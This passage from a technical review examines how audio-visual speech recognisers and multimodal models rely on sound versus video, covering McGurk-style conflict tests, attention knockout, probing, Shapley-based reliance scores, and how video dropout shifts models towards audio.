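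In every comparison, networks trained on noisy speech matched the word on the lips and the fused word more often than networks trained on clean speech. Grasse and Tata's significance tests make this evidence look stronger than it is. Three of their five chi-squared values are between 256 and 388, but two sets of 90 clips cannot produce a value above 180. Grasse and Tata must have counted clips more than once, perhaps once in each of their ten cross-validation rounds. All five comparisons would still be significant at the 1% level if the values were divided by ten.

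Grasse and Tata then trained their own network with babble at six signal-to-noise ratios, from 10 to -15 dB. The influence of the lips increased as the noise got louder, down to a ratio of -5 dB. At -10 and -15 dB, the network's output matched the word in the audio every time, a reversal they could not explain.

The same experiment with 14 people shows why a McGurk test needs a sound-only condition. Without video, participants chose the word counted as fused 74.4% of the time and the spoken word only 25.1% of the time. Most "vat" answers to a spoken "bat" would therefore occur even without lip movements. The networks mostly chose the spoken word when the video was blank, so lip movements are a better explanation for their fused responses.

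In *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, Portillo López (2026) used the classic syllables /ba/ and /ga/ with 25 Spanish speakers. AV-HuBERT processed 25 clips that combined the sound of /ba/ with the lip movements for /ga/. Each of 44 people watched one clip.

| Response | AV-HuBERT (25 clips) | People (44) |
|---|---|---|
| /ba/, as in the sound | 8 (32.0%) | 14 (31.8%) |
| /ga/, as on the lips | 0 | 6 (13.6%) |
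| /da/, the fusion | 17 (68.0%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| /pa/ | 0 | 3 (6.8%) |

When sound and lips both gave /ba/, AV-HuBERT produced /ba/ in 24 of 25 clips, so the conflicting lip movements clearly made a difference. The evidence comparing the model with people is much weaker. Portillo López describes the model's fusion rate as significantly higher than people's, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -3 to +44 percentage points. The nearly identical rates for /ba/ could also be a coincidence, since with samples this small the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction.

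The paper also doesn't explain how Portillo López obtained the syllables. AV-HuBERT is pre-trained to predict the labels of clusters of similar speech frames, not syllables, so its predictions would have to be converted.

Grasse and Tata's networks gave the fused word less often than people did and the word mouthed in the video more often, while Portillo López found the opposite for both responses. The two studies used different stimuli, languages and ways of obtaining an answer, so a McGurk rate isn't a stable property of a model like AV-HuBERT.

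### Blocking attention to one stream

Attention knockout leaves the recording intact and prevents the output tokens from retrieving information from one stream. Attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weights = softmax(scores + M)

The mask M is normally zero for every token that the model may use. Setting it to minus infinity for the audio tokens makes their attention weights zero. An experimenter can do this in a few layers at a time to find where in the network the audio matters.

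In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts sound and video. They asked it to describe 500 clips, after replacing the sound in half of them with sound from another clip. The sounds were mostly noises such as engines and animals, not speech to transcribe. Another language model scored how well each description matched what was audible and visible.

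The descriptions captured 60% of the audible content when sound and video matched, but only 23% when they didn't. Given a helicopter video with audio of a crying baby and a child talking, the model described a clear helicopter noise.

Selvakumar and colleagues then blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the audio in the final layers made the descriptions of the sound up to about 50% worse. Blocking the video there improved them by a similar proportion, bringing them close to the level for matching clips. The audio information must therefore have been available, and the video must have interfered with its use.

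On matching clips, blocking either stream lowered the score for sounds by only about 10%. When a clip shows a dog barking, for example, the model can describe the bark from the picture. Testing only on matching clips would have missed most of the conflict between sound and picture.

Attention weights alone would have been misleading about how the model used the audio. The output tokens attended strongly to the audio in the first few layers and hardly at all afterwards, yet blocking it did the most damage in the final layers. The two measurements used slightly different instructions, so they are not perfectly comparable, but they are still a reason to be careful about inferring a speech recogniser's reliance on sound from its attention.

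The method would work on Llama-AVSR. It would be even simpler to apply to Whisper-Flamingo, where blocking the added video layers would be enough. It would not work on Auto-AVSR, because the decoder receives only vectors that already combine audio and video.

Blocking attention from the output tokens doesn't close every route either. In a language model, later input tokens can draw on earlier ones, so if the video tokens come first, the audio tokens can pick up video information and pass it to the output tokens. A complete test would also block attention from audio to video tokens. As with zeros, the model was never trained with a blocked route, so some of the added errors may have little to do with reliance.

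### A captioning model that follows the sound

Video doesn't dominate every model that describes clips. In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested LAVCap, which writes captions for clips from AudioCaps, the collection Selvakumar and colleagues also used. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written reference captions. They then retrained LAVCap on captions that described both the images and the sounds, and tested it against references of the same kind.

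| Input | CIDEr, original captions | CIDEr, captions covering both |
|---|---|---|
| Original sound and images | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Black images | 0.685 | 0.018 |
| Images from another clip | 0.566 | 0.049 |
| Silence | 0.333 | 0.141 |
| Sound from another clip | 0.140 | 0.137 |

With the original captions, wrong images lower the score by 30% and wrong sound lowers it by 83%. Black images cause about half as much loss as wrong images, so the rest of the loss from wrong images comes from their misleading content.

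After retraining, losing the images lowers the score by 97% and losing the sound lowers it by 79%. The model therefore seems to have moved past balance to depend more on the images, although Ishikawa and colleagues describe it as more balanced. Black images also lower the score more than images from another clip do. If a black image merely removed information, wrong images should be at least as harmful. Black input must therefore disrupt the retrained model in some other way, which is a good reason to prefer a still image of the mouth to a black image in speech tests.

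The original AudioCaps captions mainly describe sounds, so a model can write good ones without using the images much. Matching the new references requires both sound and images, and introducing them changed the training and the scoring at the same time. In transcription, the reference is always the spoken words, and clear sound is usually enough to recognise them. We therefore can't predict what a speech recogniser will do from Qwen2.5-Omni's bias towards video or LAVCap's original bias towards sound.

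### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Probing tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a particular kind of information by training a small classifier to predict that information from them. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the rest of the model may not use it.

Papadopoulos and Harte (2025), in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, used probing to study visemes, groups of speech sounds that look alike on the lips, such as /p/, /b/ and /m/. They ran LRS3 clips through AV-HuBERT, averaged the model's vectors over the middle third of each sound, and trained a classifier to sort the results into 14 classes, including silence. With vectors from the last layer, the classifier's accuracy was 69.5% for video alone, 84.8% for video and audio with babble noise at -5 dB, and 93.3% for video and clean audio.

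The first figure shows that AV-HuBERT extracts a good deal of information about mouth shapes. Adding sound hardly improves classification of /f/ and /v/, where the teeth visibly touch the lip, but improves it much more for the barely visible viseme group that includes /k/ and /g/.

The two higher figures are weaker evidence about the video. A classifier that recognises /b/ from the sound can also label its viseme correctly, so it could reach high accuracy without any information from the lips. Running the same probe on sound alone, clean and in babble, would show how much the video adds.

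To find out whether the decoder uses this information, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the transcript changes. Selvakumar and colleagues found that a model can encode much more than it reports. On mismatched clips, the internal audio vectors of Qwen2.5-Omni contained 61.4% of the audible events, but its descriptions captured only 23%.

### What conflict tests miss

A model can behave differently when its inputs conflict than when they agree. Suppose one recogniser always gives lip movements some weight, while another ignores them when they don't match the sound. The two could transcribe ordinary clips identically. In a conflict test, the first would output some of the mouthed words and the second none, so the second would wrongly appear never to use video.

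Conversely, a conflict test can show a strong influence from video that made no difference to the ordinary transcript. If the sound is clear enough for the system to recognize "bat" without video, adding matching video changes nothing. Video of someone saying "cat" might still change the word.

In Grasse and Tata's network, representations of matching clips could be classified with 95–98% accuracy at every level of training noise. But on conflicting clips, some of the network's responses showed a growing influence of the lips and others showed none.

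Razlighi and colleagues found a component that strongly affected the output without improving it. It gave their language model direct access to lip features, alongside ten candidate transcripts from the lip reader. When they swapped in features from another clip, the proportion of gaps the system filled exactly fell from 64.4% to 41.7% on their validation clips. But the correct features didn't help compared with leaving the component out. The system filled 60.6% of gaps exactly with the component and 60.5% without it on one English test set, 22.9% either way on another, and 38.4% with it and 40.9% without it in Spanish and French.

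The swap shows that the language model had learned to use the features, but not that they contained anything useful that the candidate transcripts lacked. Measuring how much the features help requires a comparison with a system trained without them, like the comparison between separately trained audio-only and audio-visual recognisers.

An experimenter could keep the input closer to ordinary speech by changing the lip movements for only one word in a sentence. Replacing the lip movements for "bat" with those for "mat" should make almost no difference, because the two look alike, while "cat" should make more. If both replacements reduce accuracy equally, the recogniser is probably reacting to the edit itself. Hiding the lips for part of a word, as Lin and Harte did, is also a milder intervention, but it only removes information, so it doesn't show which word the model would follow if the sound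 and lips conflicted.

### Testing a score against an intervention

A reliance score should predict the effect of changing the input or blocking a pathway in ways that weren't used to calculate the score. Testing the audio share against the effect of zeroing features would be partly circular, because the share is itself calculated by zeroing features. It would be fairer to test it by freezing the mouth in the video, showing mismatched lip movements or blocking an attention pathway.

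To check the audio share, the experimenter could calculate Shapley values for every test clip and then measure how much freezing the mouth lowers the log-probability of the same emitted tokens. Clips with larger video totals should have larger drops. The comparison should use the video total, not just the video share. If audio and video have totals of 9 and 3 in one clip and 1 and 1 in another, the second has the higher video share (50% versus 25%), but freezing the mouth would probably change the first more.

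The score should also do better than simple alternatives, such as noise level or clip length. To test whether it measures how much an input helps, the experimenter would compare it with the change in WER or in the log-probability of the reference tokens. Six recognisers are too few for a reliable correlation, but the 1,321 LRS3 clips would be enough to test a score within one recogniser.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 Small, a text model. They used a tool that rewrites the model's internal state as 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Classifiers predicted from these features whether a film review was positive, and SHAP divided each classifier's output among the features. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised individual features inside GPT-2 and measured the change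 in how likely it was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

For 116 features, they calculated rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | -0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | -0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The SHAP scores only weakly predict which features have large effects, and neither correlation for direction differs significantly from zero. The linear classifier's weights predict direction much better. SHAP and two other attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more closely than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

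They also edited sentences, so they knew which features had changed, and tested whether attribution methods ranked those features above the unchanged ones. A score of 0.5 means that a method does this no more often than chance, and 1 means that it always does. The methods reached 0.79 when the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when it deleted the word that expressed the sentiment.

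These results don't show that the audio share is equally unreliable. SHAP divided the output of the classifiers, while the interventions measured the output of GPT-2, so the correlations would be weak if the classifiers used the features differently from GPT-2. Cappellazzo and colleagues avoid this mismatch by dividing the recogniser's own log-probabilities. They also divide them among moments of sound and video, not features of a text model.

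Razlighi and colleagues tested a simpler score on a practical speech task. For each candidate transcript, they measured how much its log-probability rose when a recogniser received the actual sound instead of silence, and how much it rose when a lip-reading model received the actual video instead of a frozen mouth. They added the two increases and used the total to weight a vote among their system's outputs, some of which were produced without using the damaged sound.

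When babble at -20 dB covered the whole clip, the vote selected an output made without the sound for 88% of clips. The WER was 49.8%, compared with at least 71% for any fixed setting that kept the sound. In the main test with noisy speech, the weighting rarely changed the choice, but where it did, the WER was 6.7 points lower than with equal votes. The score helped predict when the sound would do harm. However, it came from separate recognisers, so it measures how well the recording supports a transcript, not how much the speech generator relies on either stream.

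## Missing video and training that shifts a model towards audio

When a speaker turns away or switches off the camera, an audio-visual recogniser often does worse than an audio-only one, even though both receive the same sound. Chang and colleagues trained several designs on 100,000 hours of YouTube video, including one that combines sound and lip movements through cross-attention. On clean speech, that design had a WER of 19.2% with all the video and 98.3% with none. The same design trained only on sound had a WER of 17.3%.

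The usual remedy for missing video is video dropout, which blanks video frames during training. For this design, it cut the WER without video to 20.1%. But dropout can also teach a model to rely less on video even when all of it is available. A good reliance score should register any resulting shift towards audio.

### Which frames go missing

The WER depends on which frames are missing as well as how many. Another of Chang and colleagues' models, which concatenates the audio and video streams, had a WER of 25.0% in babble at 0 dB. Removing every second video frame raised it to 25.9%, while removing all the video frames raised it to 35.5%. When the missing frames were consecutive, the WER rose roughly in proportion to the length of the gap. A long gap hides all of the mouth's movement during any word inside it, whereas most of that movement is still visible when every second frame is missing.

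To count as robust in Chang and colleagues' tests, a model must match its audio-only version and never make more errors when it gets more video. A model that ignores the video can meet both conditions, because its WER never changes. One of their systems passed on clean speech with a WER of 17.28% with all the video and 17.27% with none, although video did help it in babble. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not take into account how low the WER is.

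### What video dropout costs

Yusheng Dai and colleagues measured the drawbacks of dropout in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*. They used Mandarin conversations recorded in living rooms with distant microphones, often with a television on and several people talking at once. They trained five audio-visual models with dropout rates (the share of video frames replaced with zeros) of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They tested each model with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the frames missing. The missing frames formed a continuous stretch, fell at regular intervals or made up whole clips, and the results are averages over these three patterns.

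The measure was the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Models with higher dropout rates had a lower CER when most or all of the video was missing, but a higher one when the video was complete. Dai and colleagues show this series only as curves. They give exact CERs for a related comparison, in which they varied the proportion of training clips that had missing frames:

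| Training clips with missing frames | 0% missing in test | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Half | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| All | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Audio-only model | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |

With complete video, the model trained without dropout beats the audio-only model by 4.0 points. The model whose training clips all had missing frames beats it by only 1.9 points, so dropout removed more than half the benefit of video. Dropping frames in only half the clips left a benefit of 3.4 points. All three models do worse than the audio-only model when all the video is missing.

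### Three signs of a shift towards audio

Dai and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a growing bias towards audio, and offer three pieces of evidence. The first is that, as the dropout rate rises, the error curves of the audio-visual models get closer to that of an audio-only model, which is flat because missing video can't affect it.

The second is the transcripts. Dai and colleagues calculated a CER with the audio-only model's transcript in place of the correct one, so that a lower figure means more similar transcripts. Their figures for the four models with dropout are:

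| Training dropout rate | Complete video (%) | No video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.35 | 11.65 |
| 0.3 | 10.92 | 11.12 |
| 0.5 | 10.89 | 11.02 |
| 0.7 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The column for complete video is more informative because there the audio-visual model became less accurate as its transcripts moved towards the audio-only ones. The greater similarity therefore can't be explained by both models becoming more accurate. However, the change is small. Even without any video, the transcripts differ by 10 to 12%, so most of the difference must come from something other than the lip movements, such as differences in training.

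For the third piece of evidence, Dai and colleagues gave the models the same clips with complete video and compared their internal vectors with those of the audio-only model. The vectors became more similar as the dropout rate rose. This comparison makes sense because the audio-visual models started from the weights of an audio-only model, but that also means dropout may simply have left the weights closer to where they started. Dai and colleagues show the similarities as heatmaps without averages, so it is hard to say how large the change was.

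Together, the three results make a shift towards audio likely. The loss of accuracy with complete video is the strongest evidence that the shift matters, because it doesn't depend on how one measures similarity.

### The Modality Bias Hypothesis

To explain the shift, Dai and colleagues propose the Modality Bias Hypothesis. They divide the information that a model uses for its transcript into three parts:

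- an audio-specific part, with share α
- a video-specific part, with share β
- a part common to both streams, with share γ

If babble covers the start of "bat", for example, the closed lips are video-specific information. The vowel is partly shared, because the listener can hear it and the mouth shape also narrows it down. According to the hypothesis, α grows and both β and γ shrink as the video dropout rate rises, until the model's output depends almost entirely on the sound. Dropout on the audio, the dominant stream, should instead reduce the bias.

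The experiments are consistent with the claim that audio gains influence, but they don't measure α, β or γ and can't show whether the model loses video-specific information, shared information or both. If a model stops using the mouth shape to identify a vowel but still identifies it from the sound, its transcript may not change.

In the three-way division, Dai and colleagues define the shared part through the mutual information between the audio features, the video features and the correct output. This quantity can be negative when each stream is useless without the other, as in the extreme case of two people talking at once. A negative quantity can't be a share of a total, so the hypothesis works best when the streams carry overlapping information and poorly when they depend on each other.

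### A teacher with complete video

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The two models have the same design and differ only in the video they receive:

1. Train a teacher on sound and complete video, then freeze its weights.
2. Copy those weights into a student.
3. Give both models the same sound. The teacher gets the complete video, while the student gets a version with frames blanked in half the clips.
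4. Compare the two models' hidden representations, after a softmax turns them into distributions.
5. Train the student to write the correct transcript and to keep its representations close to the teacher's. The combined loss is 0.9 × transcription loss + 0.1 × distance from the teacher.

Training with the teacher encourages the student to keep using the remaining frames and to fill the gaps from neighbouring frames and the sound. With ordinary dropout, training only rewards a correct transcript, which the student can often produce from the sound alone.

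When the video is missing completely, the system has nothing to fill the gaps from, so it skips the video part of the network and switches on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the audio part. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Dai and colleagues train the adapters separately, on sound alone.

| Model | Complete video (CER, %) | Half missing (%) | No video (%) |
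|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 21.14 | 25.57 | 26.65 |
| Ordinary dropout, started from the teacher | 21.53 | 23.65 | 25.90 |
| Distillation | 21.11 | 22.78 | 25.45 |
| Distillation and adapters | 21.11 | 22.78 | 24.94 |

Distillation removes the increase in CER that dropout causes when the video is complete, and it lowers the CER in every other condition. The adapters bring the CER without video to 0.19 points below the audio-only model's 25.13%. That margin is thin, since Dai and colleagues report no confidence intervals and the best adapters also needed extra augmented audio. Without that audio, the smallest adapters reached only 25.35%.

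Keeping audio out of the video part of the network made the student worse at every level of missing video. With complete video, its CER rose from 21.11% to 21.38%. The student evidently uses sound to repair its video features, so a Shapley calculation would have to mask those features before audio reaches them.

### Why a flat error curve can mislead

A model that loses little accuracy when frames are missing may make little use of video rather than be robust to its loss. The CER of the model whose training clips all had missing frames rises by only 2.7 points between complete video and no video. The CER of the distilled model without adapters rises by 4.3 points but is lower at every level of missing video. It rises more because this model makes more use of the video when it is available.

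A model with low sensitivity to missing video can still be using video. Dai and colleagues took recordings from headset microphones and added babble that was not in the training data. At -5 dB, the CER was 75.8% for the audio-only model, 63.8% for the model trained with heavy dropout (missing frames in every clip) and 55.7% for the full system with distillation. The benefit over audio alone was therefore 12 points with heavy dropout and 20 points with the full system. They did not test the teacher under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the 8-point difference is due to dropout.

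Reports of missing-frame tests should therefore include the curve, the error rate with complete video, and the error rate of a separate audio-only model. A flat curve counts in a model's favour only if it is also well below the audio-only model's error rate.

### When dropout does not have this cost

Video dropout doesn't always make a model worse with complete video. For Chang and colleagues' concatenation model in babble at 0 dB, it had the opposite effect:

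| Training | WER with all video (%) | WER with no video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Both streams, no dropout | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| Video blanked in half the clips | 24.3 | 31.7 |
| Video blanked in a quarter, sound in another quarter | 23.6 | 33.6 |

Blanking the video improved both scores by more than the 95% confidence intervals, but the effect depends on the type of network. In an LSTM, an older type, the same treatment raised the WER on clean speech with all the video from 18.7% to 19.6%.

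Dai and colleagues found that on LRS2 and LRS3, where the picture and sound are good, dropout works more like ordinary data augmentation and the shift towards audio is milder, so their main result may apply mostly to blurred video and noisy rooms. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) describes a model that passed a similar set of missing-video tests on LRS3 at 10 dB after training with the video dropped half the time. Such tests can't detect a shift towards audio, so this result neither supports nor contradicts Dai and colleagues' finding.

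The evidence is better for the other half of the hypothesis, that dropping the dominant stream helps. In the table above, the lowest WER with all the video came from also blanking the sound. *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a larger effect. An audio-only Whisper had an error rate of 44.4%, and adding video without dropout gave 44.6%. When the model trained on video alone half the time, its error rate fell to 36.6%. This is consistent with a shift towards video, although practice at lip reading could have made the video features more useful.

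Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends the remedies instead of repeating the dropout series. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (2025) trains a model to predict clean targets from corrupted sound and video, which is similar to using a teacher with complete input. Plain dropout is still used too. *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (2026) randomly selects sound, video or both during training, so dropout can remove either sound or video.

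Real video calls damage both streams at once, which tests with blanked frames don't reproduce. Hunag, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing*, sent LRS3 test clips through conferencing platforms. After the clips passed through Zoom, Auto-AVSR's WER rose from 19.1% to 90.3% for lip reading and from 0.9% to 33.1% with both streams. mWhisper-Flamingo's WER on Zoom was 10.4% from sound alone and 9.2% with video added, so the damaged video still helped slightly. The paper lists the same audio-visual figures in a different order for a Chinese recogniser, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The figures for mWhisper-Flamingo look more plausible because they follow its audio-only results from platform to platform.

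### A dropout series as a test of reliance scores

A researcher could use the shift that Dai and colleagues found to check a reliance score. They would need to train one model design several times at each of the five dropout rates, using the same recordings. When the models are tested with complete video, the audio share should rise with the dropout rate. If the score were unrelated to the rate, the five averages would have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in exactly that order.

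The models under test may not shift towards audio on LRS3, so the researcher should first confirm the shift without using the score, for example by checking that mismatched lip movements cause fewer errors as the dropout rate rises. If there is no shift, a constant audio share would be the correct result.

Training on blank video may also make models less disturbed by masking with zeros. Their video share could then fall, and the audio share could pass the test, even if they used real video as much as before. A second series could avoid this by replacing the video in some training clips with video of other speech. Those models would learn that the video is unreliable without seeing a blank frame. If the audio share rose in both series, familiarity with blank input would be unlikely to explain the rise.

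Nobody appears to have published such a test for speech recognition. Cappellazzo and colleagues cite the dropout study, but they calculated Shapley shares only for six finished recognisers, which differ in much more than dropout. *ShapKO* (2026) uses Shapley values to set each input's dropout rate during training for medical tasks, but does not check whether the values follow a known shift.

The closest experiment, in *MSNN-LINet* (2026), compares four dropout schedules in a network that classifies scenes from colour and depth images. It scores each stream by the accuracy lost without it. Without dropout, the network's training accuracy was about 95% with both streams but only about 20% with either alone, so each stream scored 75 to 80 points. Progressive dropout restored each stream's ability to work alone, which would lower these scores. As with ablation in speech recognisers, lower scores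 would not necessarily mean that the network uses the two streams together any differently.
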